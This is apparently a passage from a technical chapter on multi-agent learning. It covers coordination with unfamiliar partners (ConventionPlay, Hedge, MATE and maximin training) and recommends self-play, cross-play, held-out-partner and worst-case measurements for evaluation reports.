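| Game | Fictitious co-play, rigid partners | ConventionPlay, rigid partners | Fictitious co-play, adaptable partners | ConventionPlay, adaptable partners |
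| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

With adaptable partners, ConventionPlay did better in all three games. The gain over the best alternative was sometimes smaller than it appears in the table. In the matching game, for example, another population method scored 48.1. Trying out other conventions slows ConventionPlay slightly when the partner is rigid. With a partner committed to the worst convention in the matching game, it took 3 to 6 rounds to settle, compared with 1 to 3 for most other methods.

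An agent can do worse with adaptable partners than with rigid ones. When all of Task-Relay's conventions gave the same reward, the SyKLRBR method scored about 88 with rigid partners but only 9 with adaptable ones, because each agent kept waiting for the other to commit to a convention. ConventionPlay scored 83 with both kinds of partner.

Sriraman and colleagues also found that a population can contain a convention but include it too rarely. In a version of the matching game where self-play found some conventions much more often than others, giving each convention equal weight in training raised scores by up to 40%. But equal weighting can't add a convention the population lacks. All the test partners were programs, and the games had only a few conventions. Because those programs used conventions the researchers already knew about, the results don't show how well the method handles one nobody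 anticipated.

### Learning from the opponents at the table

An agent that can watch its actual opponents needs fewer assumptions about them. Human-regularised training, as in Diplodocus, uses records of past play, but an agent can also keep learning during the game. Ge and colleagues prove what such learning can achieve in a game that treats all players alike and whose payoffs sum to zero, provided that every opponent uses the same fixed strategy. If the agent uses the no-regret algorithm Hedge, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average payoff after T games is at least

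u* − C√(log(A/δ)/T).

A is the number of options, C is a constant that does not depend on the game, and u* is the payoff of the best single option against these opponents. The square-root term allows for the payoff lost while learning, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of games grows.

The best option never has a negative expected payoff. If the agent copied the opponents' strategy, all the players would be in the same position and each would average 0. This 0 is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the agent's options, so at least one option must earn 0 or more. Over enough games, the agent therefore gets at least an equal share, up to a small error.

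In Ge and colleagues' majority-vote experiment, Hedge was the algorithm that learned to choose 1 every time against opponents who each chose 1 with probability 0.51. That choice loses 1 when both opponents choose 0 and gains 1/2 when they split, so it averages

−0.49² + 2 × 0.49 × 0.51 × 1/2 = 0.0098.

In tests by Ge and colleagues, the strategy learned with Hedge earned 0.0103 per game, while strategies from self-play runs that had settled on 0 earned −0.0100.

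This difference is small and takes many games to detect. After T games, the agent has seen 2T choices, and the standard error of the share of 1s is about 0.5/√(2T). The true share exceeds one half by 0.01, and it takes about 5,000 games for the standard error to fall to half that difference. Larger differences take far fewer games to detect, but an agent that meets a stranger only once can't rely on this kind of learning.

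Opponents may also change while the agent is learning. Ge and colleagues measure this with V, the sum over all games of the largest change in the payoff of any option from one game to the next. If the opponents change together, copying the action that one of them took in the previous game guarantees an expected average of at least

−(V + 1)/T.

If payoffs shift by at most 0.001 per game over 10,000 games, V is at most 10 and the expected loss is at most 0.0011 per game. Copying works because a player who uses the same strategy as everyone else averages 0, and the copy is only one game out of date. But copying doesn't exploit weak opponents. To do that, Ge and colleagues use a more complex algorithm that keeps looking for the best current option. Its error shrinks roughly with the cube root of V/T, so it needs opponents who change slowly.

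Neither guarantee limits how much hostile opponents can hurt a strategy after learning stops. An agent that has learned to always choose 1 loses one point if both opponents switch to 0. It had been winning 0.0098 points per game, so its vulnerability is 0.0098 + 1, or about 1.01.

### Settling on a choice during play

Cooperating partners can also use what they observe to agree on a choice. People who need to pick the same object often look at it and follow each other's gaze. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATE, a method that gives artificial agents a similar ability.

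In MATE, each agent's neural network produces an attention map, a grid of weights that shows which parts of an image the network is using. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. An extra training objective rewards the agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. MATE also uses other-play, so agents can't agree on a colour or position in advance.

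In the simplest test, two agents had to pick the same card out of five after seven steps of deliberation. Agents from ordinary training always matched their own partners, but matched agents from other runs about a fifth of the time, which is chance level. Other-play agents matched at chance level even with their own partners. MATE agents matched their own partners 87.2% of the time and agents from other runs 82.3% of the time.

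The comparison with other-play is of limited use because those agents could not observe each other and so could not beat chance. Removing parts of MATE gives better evidence. Agents that received attention maps but had no training objective linking the maps to objects stayed at chance. Agents trained without other-play matched perfectly in self-play but only by chance in cross-play. The agents therefore needed both a communication channel and a learned way of using it that worked across runs.

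In a foraging game where two agents had to collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary training. In a version of Overcooked where only one cook knew the recipe, MATE scored 132.2 and the best alternative scored 125.3, but the alternative's standard error was 14.4, so the difference could be due to chance.

MATE needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and the partner has to share an attention map in a form the agent can read. An ordinary self-play agent would not have learned to use these maps, and people do not produce them. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with other agents, so they leave open whether a person's gaze could serve the same purpose.

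### Preparing for the worst partner

An agent that knows nothing about its partner can train for its maximin value, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the partner does. One way is to train it alongside an adversary that controls the other player and learns to lower the agent's payoff while the agent learns to raise it. If training succeeds, the agent ends up with a strategy that guarantees its maximin value.

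Maximin training pits the agent against an adversary that tries to minimize its payoff, which is also an ordinary opponent's goal in a two-player constant-sum game. In a cooperative game, the agent's likely partner has the opposite goal, so maximin training leads the agent to give up conventions that would work well with a friendly partner.

In the driving game, training an agent to maximize its guaranteed payoff produces one that tosses a coin to choose its side of the road. It earns the same on average with every partner, but only half of what a driver gets when both keep left. Playing more rounds with the same partner doesn't raise the guarantee if that partner may be an adversary. A driver who has kept left for a hundred rounds could still move to the right in the next one, so the guaranteed payoff per round remains one half.

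The agent gives up more in the lever game, because it has to spread its choices over all ten levers. To earn the same amount whichever lever the partner pulls, it should pull the 0.9 lever with probability of about 0.11 and each of the other nine with probability of about 0.099. It then earns about 0.099 with any partner, less than an eighth of what two other-play agents earn together.

In some games, maximin training would hardly favour good strategies over bad ones. In Hanabi, for example, a hostile partner could deliberately play the wrong cards until the group lost all its lives, so the guaranteed score would be close to 0 whatever the agent did.

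A designer can instead give the worst partner only some of the weight. Suppose a driver gives weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to a partner who keeps left. If the driver keeps left with probability p, where p is at least one half, the weighted payoff is

(1 − w)p + w(1 − p).

The best choice is to keep left every time if w is below one half and to toss a coin if w is above it. A small chance of a hostile partner therefore doesn't justify abandoning a convention that the other partners probably share. Maximin training makes more sense when hostile opponents are likely, when a bad result would be very harmful, or when a safe option gives up little, as in Aumann's game, where the guaranteed payoff equals the equilibrium payoff.

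In a competitive game with three or more players, even the best payoff an agent can guarantee itself may be lower than the designer needs. In the majority vote, for example, the best guarantee is a loss of half a point per game.

### What a training report should measure

A single score can't show how well an agent is prepared for all these partners. The lever game illustrates this with three strategies and four kinds of partner. The figures are expected payoffs, rounded to two decimal places.

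| Strategy | A copy | Another run of the same method | A partner who pulls any lever at random | The worst partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of the nine levers that pay 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| The lever that pays 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| The maximin mixture | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A lever that pays 1 scores best in self-play, the 0.9 lever scores best in cross-play, and the maximin mixture does best in the worst case. A report on a trained agent should therefore include at least four measurements.

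The self-play score shows whether the agent has learned the game and gives a baseline for measuring how much its score drops with unfamiliar partners. Researchers should also report how many runs they discarded for low scores, because a designer who trains only one agent might get one of those runs.

Researchers should report the full cross-play matrix, because an average can hide a partner with whom the agent earns nothing. They should also use enough runs to find the different conventions, and calculate error margins from pairs that don't share an agent. In one of Wolski and colleagues' versions, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every agent had played every other, those three would have been in more than half of the pairings.

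Tests with held-out partners, which played no part in training or choosing the final agent, show whether its performance carries over to partners of other designs. They should include people if the agent will work with people. The Hanabi agent averaged 20.99 with agents from other seeds but 9.15 with club players, so testing only with a cross-play matrix can miss a large drop in score. Reporting results for rigid and adaptable partners separately, as Sriraman and colleagues did, also helps because a good average could hide a failure with one kind.

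To test the worst case, researchers freeze the agent and train an attacker against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. A report should give the attacker's training budget and the number of attempts, because an attack that fails after an hour of training is weak evidence that the agent is safe. It should also state the maximin value where researchers can compute it, so readers can tell how much of the loss a safer strategy would have avoided.
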